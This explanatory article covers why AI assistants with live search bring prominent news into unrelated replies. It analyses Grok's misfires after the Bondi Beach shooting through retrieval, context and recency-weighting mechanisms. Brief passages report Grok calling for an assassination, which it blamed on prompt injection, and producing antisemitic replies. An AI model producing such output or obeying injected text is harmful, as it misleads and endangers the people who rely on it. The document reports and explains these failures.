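# Why AI assistants with live information bring recent news into unrelated answers

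## How recent news reaches an assistant

AI assistants with access to live information sometimes put a prominent news story into a reply to an unrelated question. *Grok misinformation bondi beach shooting*, from techyes, describes a December 2025 case in which the chatbot Grok answered a question about the software company Oracle's financial difficulties with a summary of the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia. Grok, which the company xAI runs on the social network X, is a live-connected assistant, meaning a chatbot whose replies can draw on material fetched at the time of the question, such as web pages or social media posts. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are also live-connected assistants when search is on.

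Each product is built around a language model, a program that continues text. Ordinary software collects text and passes it to the model. The context is all the text the model receives before it writes a reply, including instructions from the operator (the company or developer running the product), any fetched material and the user's question. Search is the most obvious way for news to enter the context, but there are several others, some of which add news before the user has typed anything.

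### From context to reply

Software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by giving a token with logit *z* the probability e^*z* divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the candidates. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. X similarly describes Grok as a model that predicts the most likely next word or symbol.

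Because the formula is exponential, a small change in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose only three continuations were possible, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. If a passage elsewhere in the context raised the second continuation's logit from 3 to 5, its probability would rise from 12% to just under 50%, even though the question was the same.

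Earlier text influences the logits through a large model's many attention heads. Each head is a small component that gives every earlier token a weight and passes forward a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. Training shapes which tokens get the most weight, and nothing in the mechanism excludes a paragraph for being about another subject. Operators put markers in the context to show where instructions end and a fetched page begins, but a head can draw on text from either side of a marker.

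### Why a new event has to be in the context

Training sets a model's numerical weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. Each model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain nothing, or too little to rely on. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, dated 1 September 2026, gives the cutoff as the end of June 2026. That model can describe an event from August 2026 only if its context contains text about the event.

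Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid, and ChatGPT replied that no capture had taken place. The model's training cutoff was September 2024. Two days after the attack, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it ran a web search and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model that quickly, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) points out, so it is more likely that only the second question triggered a search. The two replies illustrate how an answer about recent news can depend on whether the assistant searches, but they are too few to show how often it fails to do so.

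When a model gives correct details of an event after its training cutoff, text about that event was almost certainly in its context. This inference is strongest for events from the same day. It is weaker for events several months old, because the operator may have switched to a newer model whose training data covers them, and X says it may share public posts and conversations with xAI for training.

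### Text that is there before any search

When somebody asks a live-connected assistant why Oracle is short of money, the context already begins with a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before every conversation to inform and instruct the model. Users normally do not see it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses the system prompt in its own apps to give Claude information such as the current date at the start of every conversation. Developers who reach a model through an API, the interface for other people's software, do not get that prompt and can supply their own, but the model's provider may also add one. The programmer Willison reports in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that in August 2025 he asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, even with his own system prompt in place. He concluded that OpenAI was adding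 a hidden one.

A date in the system prompt lets the model work out how long ago its training ended, but it contains no news. News enters the prompt when the operator writes it in, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a short notice about US export controls that had briefly suspended two other Claude models after Opus 5's training cutoff. Such a notice is in the prompt whatever the user asks about.

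xAI, which according to a product profile titled *Grok* took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, keeps a public repository of prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the @grok account on X. The files are templates. In the version of May 2025, which Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reposted, a line telling Grok that it can search the web and X for real-time information appears only if search is on, and a passage about past conversations appears only if memory is on. Two people using Grok on the same day could thus get different system prompts. Nor does the repository settle what Grok received on a particular day: when xAI explained a run of antisemitic replies in July 2025, it blamed prompt text that, as Willison found, was missing from the published history.

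Stored notes about the user may come next. The operator's software keeps them, and the user can usually inspect or delete them. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise organizations, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026. X may also pass a person's posts, interests and engagement to xAI to personalize Grok, unless the person opts out, but it does not specify whether any of this goes into the context as text. A news event enters the context this way when the user has brought it up before. If someone spent last week asking about a shooting, a note about it might be in the context when they ask the question on Oracle.

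Search results fetched for one question stay in the conversation's context for later questions, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* states that developers pay for them again as input at each later turn. If a user asks about the morning's headlines and then about Oracle, the model has both sets of material in its context when it answers the second question.

When a user asks in public, the assistant may also receive the surrounding thread, where strangers control the text. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. For a sample of 41,735 interactions over three months, they collected the opening post, the post directly above the request, the request and Grok's reply, where these existed. This came to 142,895 posts, or about 3.4 per interaction, so people mostly called Grok into discussions already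 under way. The reconstruction does not establish how much of a thread Grok receives, but thread text can change its answers. Information Age reported that after the Bondi Beach shooting, a user gave Grok the contents of a fraudulent article, and Grok then repeated the article's invented name for the man who had disarmed a gunman.

### The search and what it brings back

A language model cannot open a web page by itself, but it can write a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives it an input, such as a search engine and a query. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from there and may write another call. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

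Products differ in when they search. Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, such as recent events, prices, or companies that may have changed. It answers directly when the request involves established facts, mathematics, creative writing, greetings or material already in the conversation. Developers can use the system prompt to change when Claude searches, and they can cap the number of searches. The question about Oracle's finances depends on current information, so searching would be the right decision and any fault would come from a later step.

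In OpenAI's newer interface for developers, the model can search or not, depending on the input. The older interface uses a dedicated search model that always retrieves web material before it responds, presumably even when the request is for a poem or a sum. In ChatGPT, search can start automatically, or the user can select it from a menu. X leaves the choice to Grok. How the automatic choice works in these products is not public, and Columbia Journalism Review suspects that the process changes constantly.

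Operators mostly publish information about searches that should happen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched on 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections. The post includes no rate for unnecessary searches, which also occur. In July 2025, xAI said that when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it searched the internet because it did not have one, and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler" (statement reproduced by Willison). The search brought in recent news even though the question had nothing to do with it.

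The next step is to word the search query. In one mode of the web search that Microsoft offers to developers, the software passes the user's question straight to the search tool. ChatGPT usually rewrites the question into one or more queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might add the year and search "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Saved memories can also affect the rewriting, so a note about the user may influence the answer both through the search and as text in the context.

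In retrieval, a search system picks a manageable number of documents from a vast collection, by shared words or similar meaning. A reranker, typically a slower and more thorough model, then scores those documents against the query and reorders them, and only the top of the list goes to the assistant. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" intended to favour relevance and reliability. According to xAI's *X Search*, Grok can search X by keyword or by meaning, search for users, or fetch a whole thread, and keyword results are sorted by Top or by Latest. Developers can limit the keyword and meaning searches to certain dates or accounts. These limits do not apply to thread fetches, so a developer who excludes this week's posts could still get this week's replies to an older post.

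Many parties share control over this material. The search provider decides the ranking, the developer may restrict the sources, and anyone can publish a page or post that ends up in the results. News can enter because its coverage shares words with the query, because the ranking favours new documents, or because a page that answers the question also shows the day's headlines in a sidebar. Searches can also return a lot of material, as in a sample usage report from xAI where two searches returned 44 posts and three user profiles.

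### Entering the context and being used

A fetched story about a shooting turns up in an answer about Oracle only after two errors. The software puts the story into the context, and the model then uses it.

Unrelated news can be kept out when the context is assembled by skipping unnecessary searches, improving the query or the reranker, or filtering the results. The basic version of Claude's search tool puts every result into the context, and Anthropic acknowledges that "much of that content can be irrelevant to the request". In versions from February 2026 onwards, Claude can write and run a short program that filters the results first. The stated purpose is to save tokens, but this step could also remove an unrelated news story. However, the same model writes the filter and the answer, so poor judgment about what is relevant could affect both. The filter also applies only to search results,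 not to notices in the system prompt, stored notes or earlier posts in the thread.

The other safeguard is the model's ability to ignore irrelevant material, which assistants with live information rely on constantly. OpenAI lets developers see every web address a model consulted as well as the ones it cited, and the consulted list is often longer. Irrelevant text is thus common in the context, and it usually does no visible harm. But a missing citation is only weak evidence that a page had no effect, because text can shift the model's next-token probabilities without being cited.

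Developers can therefore partly trace how an unrelated news story got into a reply by checking whether it was among the search results. People who see only the reply can't check this. They can infer from Grok's answer about Oracle that text about Bondi Beach was in the context, since the shooting had only just entered the news, but they can't tell whether that text came from a search, the thread or somewhere else.

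## What counts as an intrusion, and the clearest recorded case

Grok's reply about Oracle is plainly a mistake. Other replies are harder to classify, and nobody can count mistakes of this kind without a definition that covers them too. An intrusion is a passage in a reply that meets three conditions:

- It concerns a salient event, which is a news event that dominates current coverage and online discussion.
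- It does nothing to answer the user's question.
- It would be absent if the material about the event had not been in the context.

Off-topic material counts as an intrusion only if it concerns a salient news event. A paragraph on Roman tax law in answer to the Oracle question would also have been a failure, but not an intrusion. Salience is a matter of degree and differs between countries, so anyone counting intrusions has to choose the event before looking at the replies, perhaps by requiring that it account for a certain share of that day's posts.

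The condition about the context is a claim about cause, which a developer can test by running the same request many times with the event's text in the context and many times without it. A single pair of replies is weak evidence, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the event came up in 8 of 100 replies with the text and in none of 100 without it, the text would be the likely cause. xAI used this general method in July 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company says it ran ablations, which are experiments that remove part of the input to see what changes, and traced unwanted replies to particular lines in Grok's instructions.

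This condition excludes material that a model produces from its training alone. In *Foreign code in agent response*, a thread on the Cursor coding assistant's forum, a user worried about unfamiliar code in the middle of a reply. Cursor's staff checked the logs, found no link to any other account, and concluded that the model had produced generic template code from patterns in its training.

To count as an intrusion, the reply must also come from the context that contained the user's question. If the software sends someone a reply that the model wrote for another person, the model had no chance to leave out the irrelevant material. This is a delivery error and needs a different fix.

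A reply that looks like an intrusion, but whose cause nobody has established, is an apparent intrusion.

### Kinds of relevance

Whether a passage helps answer a question depends on what relevance means. The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), argued that people in a conversation expect each other's contributions to serve its purpose. One of the rules he derived from this, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant." In one of his examples, someone standing by a car says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply is relevant because the garage may be open and have petrol to sell.

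Grice also observed that listeners assume speakers are following the maxim, so when a remark seems irrelevant, they look for a connection. A reader who asks about Oracle's finances and gets an account of a mass shooting may therefore wrongly suspect that the company was involved, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

Grice admitted that his short maxim hid difficult questions about the different kinds of relevance. Three kinds matter here:

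- **Topical relevance:** the material shares a subject with the question.
- **Evidential relevance:** the material changes how probable some answer is. In symbols, evidence E is relevant to a hypothesis H if P(H | E) differs from P(H).
- **Practical relevance:** the material changes what the person asking has reason to do.

Suppose an investor thinks Oracle has a 10% chance of defaulting within five years. News that a bank has refused to lend to the company has evidential relevance because it might raise that estimate to 15%, while news of the shooting would not change it.

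News is often relevant in one way but not in another. If somebody asks on the day of the Bondi Beach shooting when high tide is there, the shooting has no bearing on the tide, but it matters a great deal to a person who plans to swim there that evening. If the question is about the tides of 1985, the shooting shares only a place name with it.

A passage helps answer a question if it has evidential or practical relevance. Topical relevance is enough only when the user asks for an overview, as in "What is happening at Bondi Beach?"

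### False statements, injected instructions and warnings

News in an answer is an intrusion if it is irrelevant, even if it is accurate. A correct summary of the attack would be an intrusion in a reply about Oracle, while the wrong name in reply to a user who asks who disarmed the gunman would be false but on topic. High accuracy on news questions is therefore no evidence that an assistant keeps news out of other answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit from February 2026, tested six chatbots with 150 multiple-choice questions a day, drawn from that day's BBC reporting. Grok 4 answered 95.0% correctly over the two weeks. Because every question was about the news, the audit could not detect news in answers about other subjects.

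Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody plants instructions in text a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. In August 2026 Grok blamed such an attack after falsely accusing Musk and calling for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). An intrusion doesn't require an attacker or an instruction, since an ordinary news report can cause one. But an injection can also cause intrusions, for example if the planted instruction is to mention the shooting in every reply.

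A warning about a prominent event the user didn't ask about is warranted if it is practically relevant to the request. For example, an assistant asked for a picnic spot near Bondi Beach on the evening of the attack should mention the shooting. A definition of intrusion that counted this as a failure would reward assistants for withholding useful information.

### Hard cases

**A travel question during an airspace closure.** Somebody asks how long the flight from London to Dubai takes on a day when a conflict has closed airspace along the route. If airlines are taking a longer route, the closure has evidential relevance because the usual figure of about seven hours is wrong. It also has practical relevance for people about to travel. The assistant can't tell who they are, but it can estimate the average benefit of a warning. If one asker in 20 is about to fly, and a warning would save each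 of those travellers three hours, the average benefit is nine minutes per asker, while reading the warning takes each asker a few seconds.

Three more paragraphs on the conflict would add almost nothing to that benefit, so they would be an intrusion even though the opening sentence was not. This is why the definition applies to passages rather than whole replies.

During a week of falling share prices, a student asks why the stock market crashed in 1929. This week's losses are no evidence about 1929, but a short comparison might still help, for example by using this year's investors to explain what it means to buy shares with borrowed money. Under the definition, mentioning the losses is therefore an intrusion only if it reports the news without explaining anything about 1929.

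Good teachers often make such digressions, and students like them, but a teacher usually chooses a parallel because it fits. If the crash of 1987 would have been a closer match, and the assistant passes over it only when this week's headlines are in its context, the prominence of the news probably determined the choice. Reasonable people will still disagree about individual replies.

**A news event can influence a reply that never mentions it.** The day after an air crash, somebody asks whether to fly or drive from Sydney to Melbourne. The assistant recommends driving and does not mention the crash, but it would have recommended flying if the crash reports had not been in its context. One crash barely changes the risk of flying, so the reports did not justify changing the recommendation.

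Text about a news event can tilt a reply that contains no material about the event. This is context contamination, a broader term than intrusion that covers any change in a reply caused by text in the context that gives no reason for the change. A tilted reply may do more harm than an intrusion, since the reader sees nothing odd in it. The definition of an intrusion excludes tilted replies because detecting them takes a different method. An intrusion is visible in a single reply, while a tilt shows up only when somebody compares many replies written with and without the event's text. A low count of intrusions therefore doesn't rule out a good deal of hidden influence.

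### What Grok did on 14 December 2025

On Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and sending 42 to hospital. A shopkeeper, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers, and a video of this spread quickly. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025) reported that by Sunday morning in the United States, Grok was giving strange replies to users on X.

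Three of the replies answered questions that had nothing to do with the attack:

- **Oracle.** The question about the company's finances got a summary of the shooting and its aftermath.
- **A British police initiative.** A user asked Grok to verify a claim about it. Grok wrote about Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump presidency, and about the odds that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate of 2024, would run again. O'Brien, in *Grok is spreading misinformation about the Bondi Beach shooting*, adds that the reply first stated the day's date and then gave poll numbers for Harris.
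- **Mifepristone.** A user asked about this drug, which is used for abortions, and Grok gave information about taking acetaminophen, a common painkiller, during pregnancy.

Only the Oracle reply counts as an apparent intrusion. The other two were just as irrelevant, but neither was about the day's main news event. Still, an explanation that covers only the Oracle reply would leave out much of what went wrong that morning.

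There is a little more evidence that Grok brought up the attack in unrelated answers. Engadget's *Grok is spreading inaccurate info again* states that Grok gave information about the shooting in response to unrelated requests, but the article does not describe those requests. Information Age found a post in which Grok gave a false and off-topic reply to someone asking how to create a children's book, mentioning "Edward Crabtree", the invented hero from the fraudulent article.

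xAI gave no cause. It answered both Gizmodo and Information Age with what seems to have been an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies." Unlike in July, outsiders had only the replies themselves to go on.

### Errors about the attack itself

Most of the coverage was about a separate problem, Grok's false answers to people who asked about the attack. Grok named Crabtree as the man who had disarmed the gunman, and it misidentified the injured al Ahmed in a photograph as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. It also wrote that a victim had staged his injuries, according to researchers cited in The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. These answers were harmful, but they were not intrusions, because information about the attack was relevant to the questions.

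Ordinary mistakes can explain several of them. Crabtree's name came from the fraudulent article, and Grok may have matched the photograph to an older event in its training data. Grok also confused the attack with a shooting that happened a few hours earlier at Brown University in Rhode Island, which is easy to do when reports of both are arriving at once.

Two replies are harder to explain this way. When asked about the video of al Ahmed and the gunman, Grok called it "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree". ForkLog's *Grok Spreads Misinformation About Shooting in Australia* (2025) reproduces the post, which also describes a parking lot, a falling branch and a damaged car. Such specific details are unlikely to have come from footage of a man seizing a gun, but they could fit a different video.

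The other reply began with a paragraph that looks like a competent answer to another person's question about whether Israeli forces were deliberately shooting civilians in Gaza. The paragraph cited reports from doctors there and Israeli denials. The reply then questioned whether al Ahmed's struggle with the gunman was authentic.

### Poor search results or a distracted model

Grok may have searched for the right thing and got the wrong material, or worded its search badly. The mifepristone reply fits this explanation well. Both drugs come up in discussions of pregnancy, and acetaminophen had been in the news since September, when President Trump linked its use in pregnancy to autism. A search that matches text by meaning could easily have returned articles about the wrong drug. Grok also described footage of the gunfight as showing Tropical Cyclone Alfred, which had struck Australia earlier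 that year. A search for Australian beach videos might have produced that error.

The Oracle reply fits less well. A search might have fallen back on the day's biggest story if nobody had been writing about Oracle, but the company's debt was already a well-known worry. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*, quote Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, who told Fortune in October that the first thing on her screen every morning was the price of insurance against an Oracle default. Recent material on the subject almost certainly existed. If a search returned the shooting instead, it must have failed badly, perhaps because the query left out the word "Oracle".

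Another possibility is that Grok had both the information it needed to answer about Oracle and text about the shooting, and wrote about the shooting anyway. Experiments show that unrelated text can distract models, but a distracted model often still gives part of the answer. For example, Grok might mention Crabtree while giving advice on a children's book. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reports that even in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up South Africa, it first gave a baseball podcast the statistic the podcast had asked for. Press accounts of the Oracle reply don't mention any answer about Oracle.

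Distraction by a big story also doesn't explain the reply about the police initiative, because neither Harris's prospects nor Project 2025 was the big story that day. If the model responded to whatever was most prominent in its context, that context must have contained a good deal of American politics from a source other than news of the attack.

### Requests matched with the wrong context

The remaining explanation is a mix-up in the software around the model. An assistant on X handles many requests at once, and each has its own question, thread and search results. If the software pairs a request with another request's context, the user will get a bizarre reply even if the model works perfectly.

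Suppose that 1% of requests receive another request's context, chosen at random, and that 30% of all requests concern the attack. Then 1% × 30% = 0.3% of requests receive a context about the attack by chance. Both percentages are invented for illustration. Out of a million requests, 10,000 would go wrong, as follows:

| The user's question | Receives a context about the attack | Receives a context about something else |
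|---|---:|---:|
| About the attack | 900 | 2,100 |
| About something else | 2,100 | 4,900 |

The Oracle reply would be one of the 2,100 in the lower left. The attack would supply 3,000 of the 10,000 wrong contexts, far more than any other subject. A topic with 2% of the traffic would supply only 200. Users would repeatedly see the same news story in unrelated answers, even though neither the search nor the model was biased toward news.

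The table also shows that in a random mix-up, for every question on another subject that got an answer about the attack, one question about the attack would get an answer on another subject. The palm tree and the paragraph on Gaza look like such cases. In more than twice as many replies, neither the question nor the answer would concern the attack, and the police reply looks like one of those. A mix-up would also explain its opening, since an answer to somebody asking about Harris's chances might well begin with the date of the latest polls. Poor search results and distraction by news don't predict this pattern as directly.

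A much rarer fault would have been enough to produce the handful of cases the press described. Mei and colleagues' count of posts calling on Grok in August 2025 comes to about a million a day. At that volume, an error in one request in 10,000 would spoil 100 replies a day. On the same assumption about traffic, 21 of those replies would bring the attack into an answer about something else.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a fault of this type from 2023, in which requests shared a connection to a store of temporary data. If the software cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the result, the result stayed in the queue and the next request could pick it up. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the data had the expected format and the software accepted it, even when it belonged to another user. The bug affected stored data, not the text given to the model,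 so it is a precedent only for the mechanism. A major news event could make such faults more common, because surges in traffic tend to cause delays and cancelled requests.

When software loses a user's question, the reply can look much like an answer to someone else's question. In July 2025, requilence (2025) reported ChatGPT replies that seemed to come from other people's private conversations. OpenAI replied that audio recordings above certain limits had been reduced to an empty query, to which the model had then written a coherent answer. An empty query could not by itself explain the Oracle reply, because a model with an empty context would have had no information about the attack. But if Grok's software had dropped the question and kept a thread or search results about the shooting, a summary of the shooting would be a natural response.

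Some evidence counts against a random swap of whole contexts. If one request in 1,000 concerned medicines in pregnancy, a random swap would match a mifepristone question with that subject only 0.1% of the time, so a search error is a much better explanation for the acetaminophen reply. The Gaza reply went on to discuss al Ahmed, which suggests that the model had received the user's question. This could happen if the system attached another user's search results to the right question. In that case, the model could have noticed that the results were irrelevant, and if the same fault produced the Oracle reply, that reply would be a true intrusion.

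X encodes the time of posting in each post's number, and the numbers of the palm-tree and Gaza replies put them about 11 minutes apart. This is suggestive but weak evidence of a temporary fault, because journalists were collecting examples from a short period. They also picked out replies that looked strange, so we can't tell from their examples what share of the failures involved the attack. xAI could compare that share with the attack's share of all requests. If the two were equal, a random mix-up would be enough to explain the pattern. If 60% of the failures involved the attack but only 30% of the requests did, something would have been favouring the news.

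Because Grok's replies on X are public, outsiders could also have checked for a mix-up. A post asking Grok about a video of a man in a palm tree, made shortly before the misplaced reply appeared, would come close to proving one. None of the press reports describes such a post.

A mix-up explains more of that morning's replies than poor search results or a distracted model, but only a search error explains the mifepristone reply well, so more than one thing may have gone wrong. The Oracle reply is the clearest recorded case of recent news in an unrelated answer, but on its own it fits all three explanations, so the model may not have misjudged relevance at all.

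### Comparable cases in 2026

The press seems not to have reported an equally clear case from 2026, for Grok or any other assistant. It did report other kinds of failure. Columbia Journalism Review described ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture in January, which was the opposite of an intrusion. In August, Grok gave some users gibberish, which its official account called a "rare temporary generation glitch", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*. No news story displaced an answer in that case.

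The lack of reports is weak evidence that intrusions have stopped. Anyone can read Grok's replies on X, including journalists looking for mistakes, but most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are private. If a stray paragraph about the news appeared in one, it would probably puzzle the user and go unreported.

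## Why search favours recent news

Many search systems use recency weighting, which means ranking newer pages higher because they are newer. When two pages fit a query equally well, these systems put the newer one first, and some do so even when it fits less well. This helps assistants give current answers, but it can also push the day's biggest story into the results for a question about something else. Unrelated news can also appear for other reasons, such as when an assistant searches for something that doesn't exist.

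### From news archives to AI search

Recency weighting is much older than chatbots. *Time-Based Language Models* (Li and Croft, 2003) extended search methods that rank documents by their probability of being relevant to a query. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(query | document) × P(document). The first factor measures how well the document's words fit the query. The second is the prior, the document's probability of being relevant before anyone types a query. Earlier systems usually gave every document the same prior. Li and Croft favoured newer documents by making the prior fall exponentially with age.

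They designed the method only for queries that favour very recent documents. They identified this type among the test queries of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The method performed as well as or better than the best existing rules of thumb for including dates in a ranking.

Web search engines also favour recent pages more for some queries than for others. Google has several "query deserves freshness" systems, and *How results are automatically generated* gives freshness as an example of a ranking factor whose weight depends on the query. A page's age should matter more in a search for election results than in one for the boiling point of water.

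Because of this selectivity, new pages get no extra weight for a question about the tides of 1985. They do for a question about Oracle's finances, and they should, because those change from week to week. But the extra weight depends only on a page's age, so a report on a shooting gets as much of it as an equally recent report on Oracle.

Assistants seem to cite newer pages than ordinary search returns. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars to three assistants and to Google, then compared the ages of the pages the assistants cited with those of Google's top ten results. For electronics, the median age was 62 days for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 80 for GPT-4o and 90 for Perplexity Sonar Pro, compared with 130 for Google. For cars, the assistants' medians ranged from 148 to 217 days, and Google's was 493.

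The comparison has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues could find dates for only 44% of Google's pages about cars, and the undated pages might be older or newer than the rest. They also counted only the pages the assistants cited, so the comparison can't show whether the search returned newer pages or the models chose the newer ones from a mixed list.

### How an unrelated story can rank first

The usual formula gives a document of age Δ the weight

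w(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h),

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for the weight to halve. A new document has a weight of 1, a document one half-life old has a weight of 0.5, and after two half-lives the weight is 0.25. The same curve can be written as e^(−λΔ), with λ = ln 2/h.

The system then combines this weight with a relevance score s, which usually measures how similar the document and the query are in meaning. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, describe two ways to do this:

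- **Multiplicative:** the score is s × w.
- **Additive:** the score is αs + (1 − α)w, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose a page about Oracle's debt has a relevance of 0.80 and is 60 days old, while a story about a shooting has a relevance of 0.30 and has just come out. These numbers are invented. Under the multiplicative formula, the half-life decides which comes first:

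| Half-life | Score of the Oracle page | Score of the shooting story | Ranked first |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 14 days | 0.04 | 0.30 | Shooting story |
| 30 days | 0.20 | 0.30 | Shooting story |
| 42 days | 0.30 | 0.30 | About equal |
| 90 days | 0.50 | 0.30 | Oracle page |
| 365 days | 0.71 | 0.30 | Oracle page |

The crossover is at a half-life of h = 60 / log₂(0.80/0.30), or about 42 days. It depends heavily on how low a relevance score the retriever gives the off-topic story. If that score were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the story would rank higher only with a half-life under 20 days.

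Some systems do use half-lives this short. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, uses 30 days, according to Wei and colleagues. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses 14 days by default. The half-lives used by the search tools in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, if any, are not public.

The additive formula is much safer in this example. With α = 0.7, the default in *Freshness and the Limits*, the story scores 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. The Oracle page scores 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 from relevance alone, so it ranks first however old it is. With a 30-day half-life, α would have to fall below 0.6 for the story to rank first.

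Wei and colleagues nonetheless consider the multiplicative formula more suitable when a language model needs fresh material, because it discounts stale pages more heavily. In their example of ten items, the most similar item is nearly two half-lives old. It drops to ninth under the multiplicative formula but only to third under the additive one. The item ranked eighth on similarity rises to third under the multiplicative formula because it is almost new.

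A third option is to cap the advantage of new documents. *vstash* (2026) describes a search tool for AI agents that multiplies each score by 1 + B × e^(−0.05 × age in days). B is zero by default, which switches the boost off. With B = 1, a new document's score doubles and an old one's barely changes. In the example, this would give the shooting story 0.60 and the Oracle page 0.84.

The effect also depends on when the system applies the weight. Many systems first draw up a shortlist by relevance alone and use age only to reorder it. A story about a shooting would then have to make the shortlist for a search about Oracle before being recent could help it. But the shortlist can exclude new material that the user needs. *Freshness and the Limits* therefore scores the whole collection in its tests of freshness, and Wei and colleagues build age into the search itself. Both choices make it easier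 to find a new page with a modest relevance score, whether or not it is on topic.

Decay alone is still an unlikely explanation for Grok's reply about Oracle. With a 30-day half-life, any page on Oracle with a relevance of 0.80 would outrank the shooting story until the page was about six weeks old. Oracle's debt was a prominent business story in December 2025, so there should have been plenty of pages newer than that. Decay is a better explanation when the good sources are old, as they are for most questions about history, grammar or cooking. But a selective system should leave recency weighting off for those questions.

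### News can win without a preference for new dates

A major event produces a great many similar articles and posts, and each one is another chance for a retriever to make a mistake. Suppose each article has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting a misleadingly high relevance score for a given query. With ten articles, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With 1,000, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

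This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. They are not when outlets copy the same agency report, so the real increase would be smaller. But if one copy scores highly for the wrong query, the others probably will too, and together they could fill the list of results.

Search engines have ways to limit repetition. For instance, if a page appears as a featured snippet, Google does not list it again on the first page of results. Other ranking methods trade some relevance for novelty, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Laws of Context Allocation*. A simple version scores each document as half its relevance minus half its similarity to the closest document already chosen.

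Rewarding novelty removes duplicate stories about the shooting, but it can also help one such story get selected. Suppose the system has already chosen one article on Oracle's debt. A second article on the debt, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90 to the first, would score 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. A story about the shooting, with a relevance of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.10, would score 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 and take second place.

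Many retrievers also return a fixed number of results. In the standard form of search by meaning, the system returns the *k* documents most similar to the query, however weak that similarity is. If *k* is 10 and only three documents fit, the system also returns seven that don't. When the remaining candidates are about equally similar to the query, a subject that makes up much of the collection is likely to appear among those seven. The system doesn't choose them at random, but if it did, and 30% of the candidates concerned the shooting, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.7^7, or about 92%.

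A keyword search that requires every result to contain the query's words may instead return nothing. A search for "Oracle" could then return news of the shooting only if a page or post mentioned both. Grok can search X by keyword or by meaning, so either behaviour is possible there.

When a search returns a fixed number of results, narrow or unusual questions are the most likely to bring in irrelevant ones, because there may be too few relevant results to fill the list. The Oracle question was neither narrow nor unusual, so a search on the right subject should have found enough relevant results.

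### Whether language models prefer newer dates

The reranker that puts search results in their final order is often a language model. It might favour new pages without anybody intending it, unlike a formula that lowers a page's score with age using a half-life somebody chose.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, used invented dates to test whether models favour recent text. For each of 129 queries from two TREC collections, they had seven models rank the top 100 passages. They then added a publication date to each passage, without changing its text, and had the models rank the list again. The passage in last place was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below, so the passage in first place appeared to be from 1926.

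All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. The average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.78 years, depending on the model and the collection. The largest shift came from LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta, and the smallest from Qwen2.5-72B, one of Alibaba's larger models. The furthest any single passage moved was 95 places. Larger models generally shifted less than smaller ones from the same company.

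In this design, one place in the ranking equals one year, so a shift of 4.78 years means the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked about five places lower on average. If the dates had completely reversed the list, the top ten would have become 90 years newer, so the content still mostly determined the ranking.

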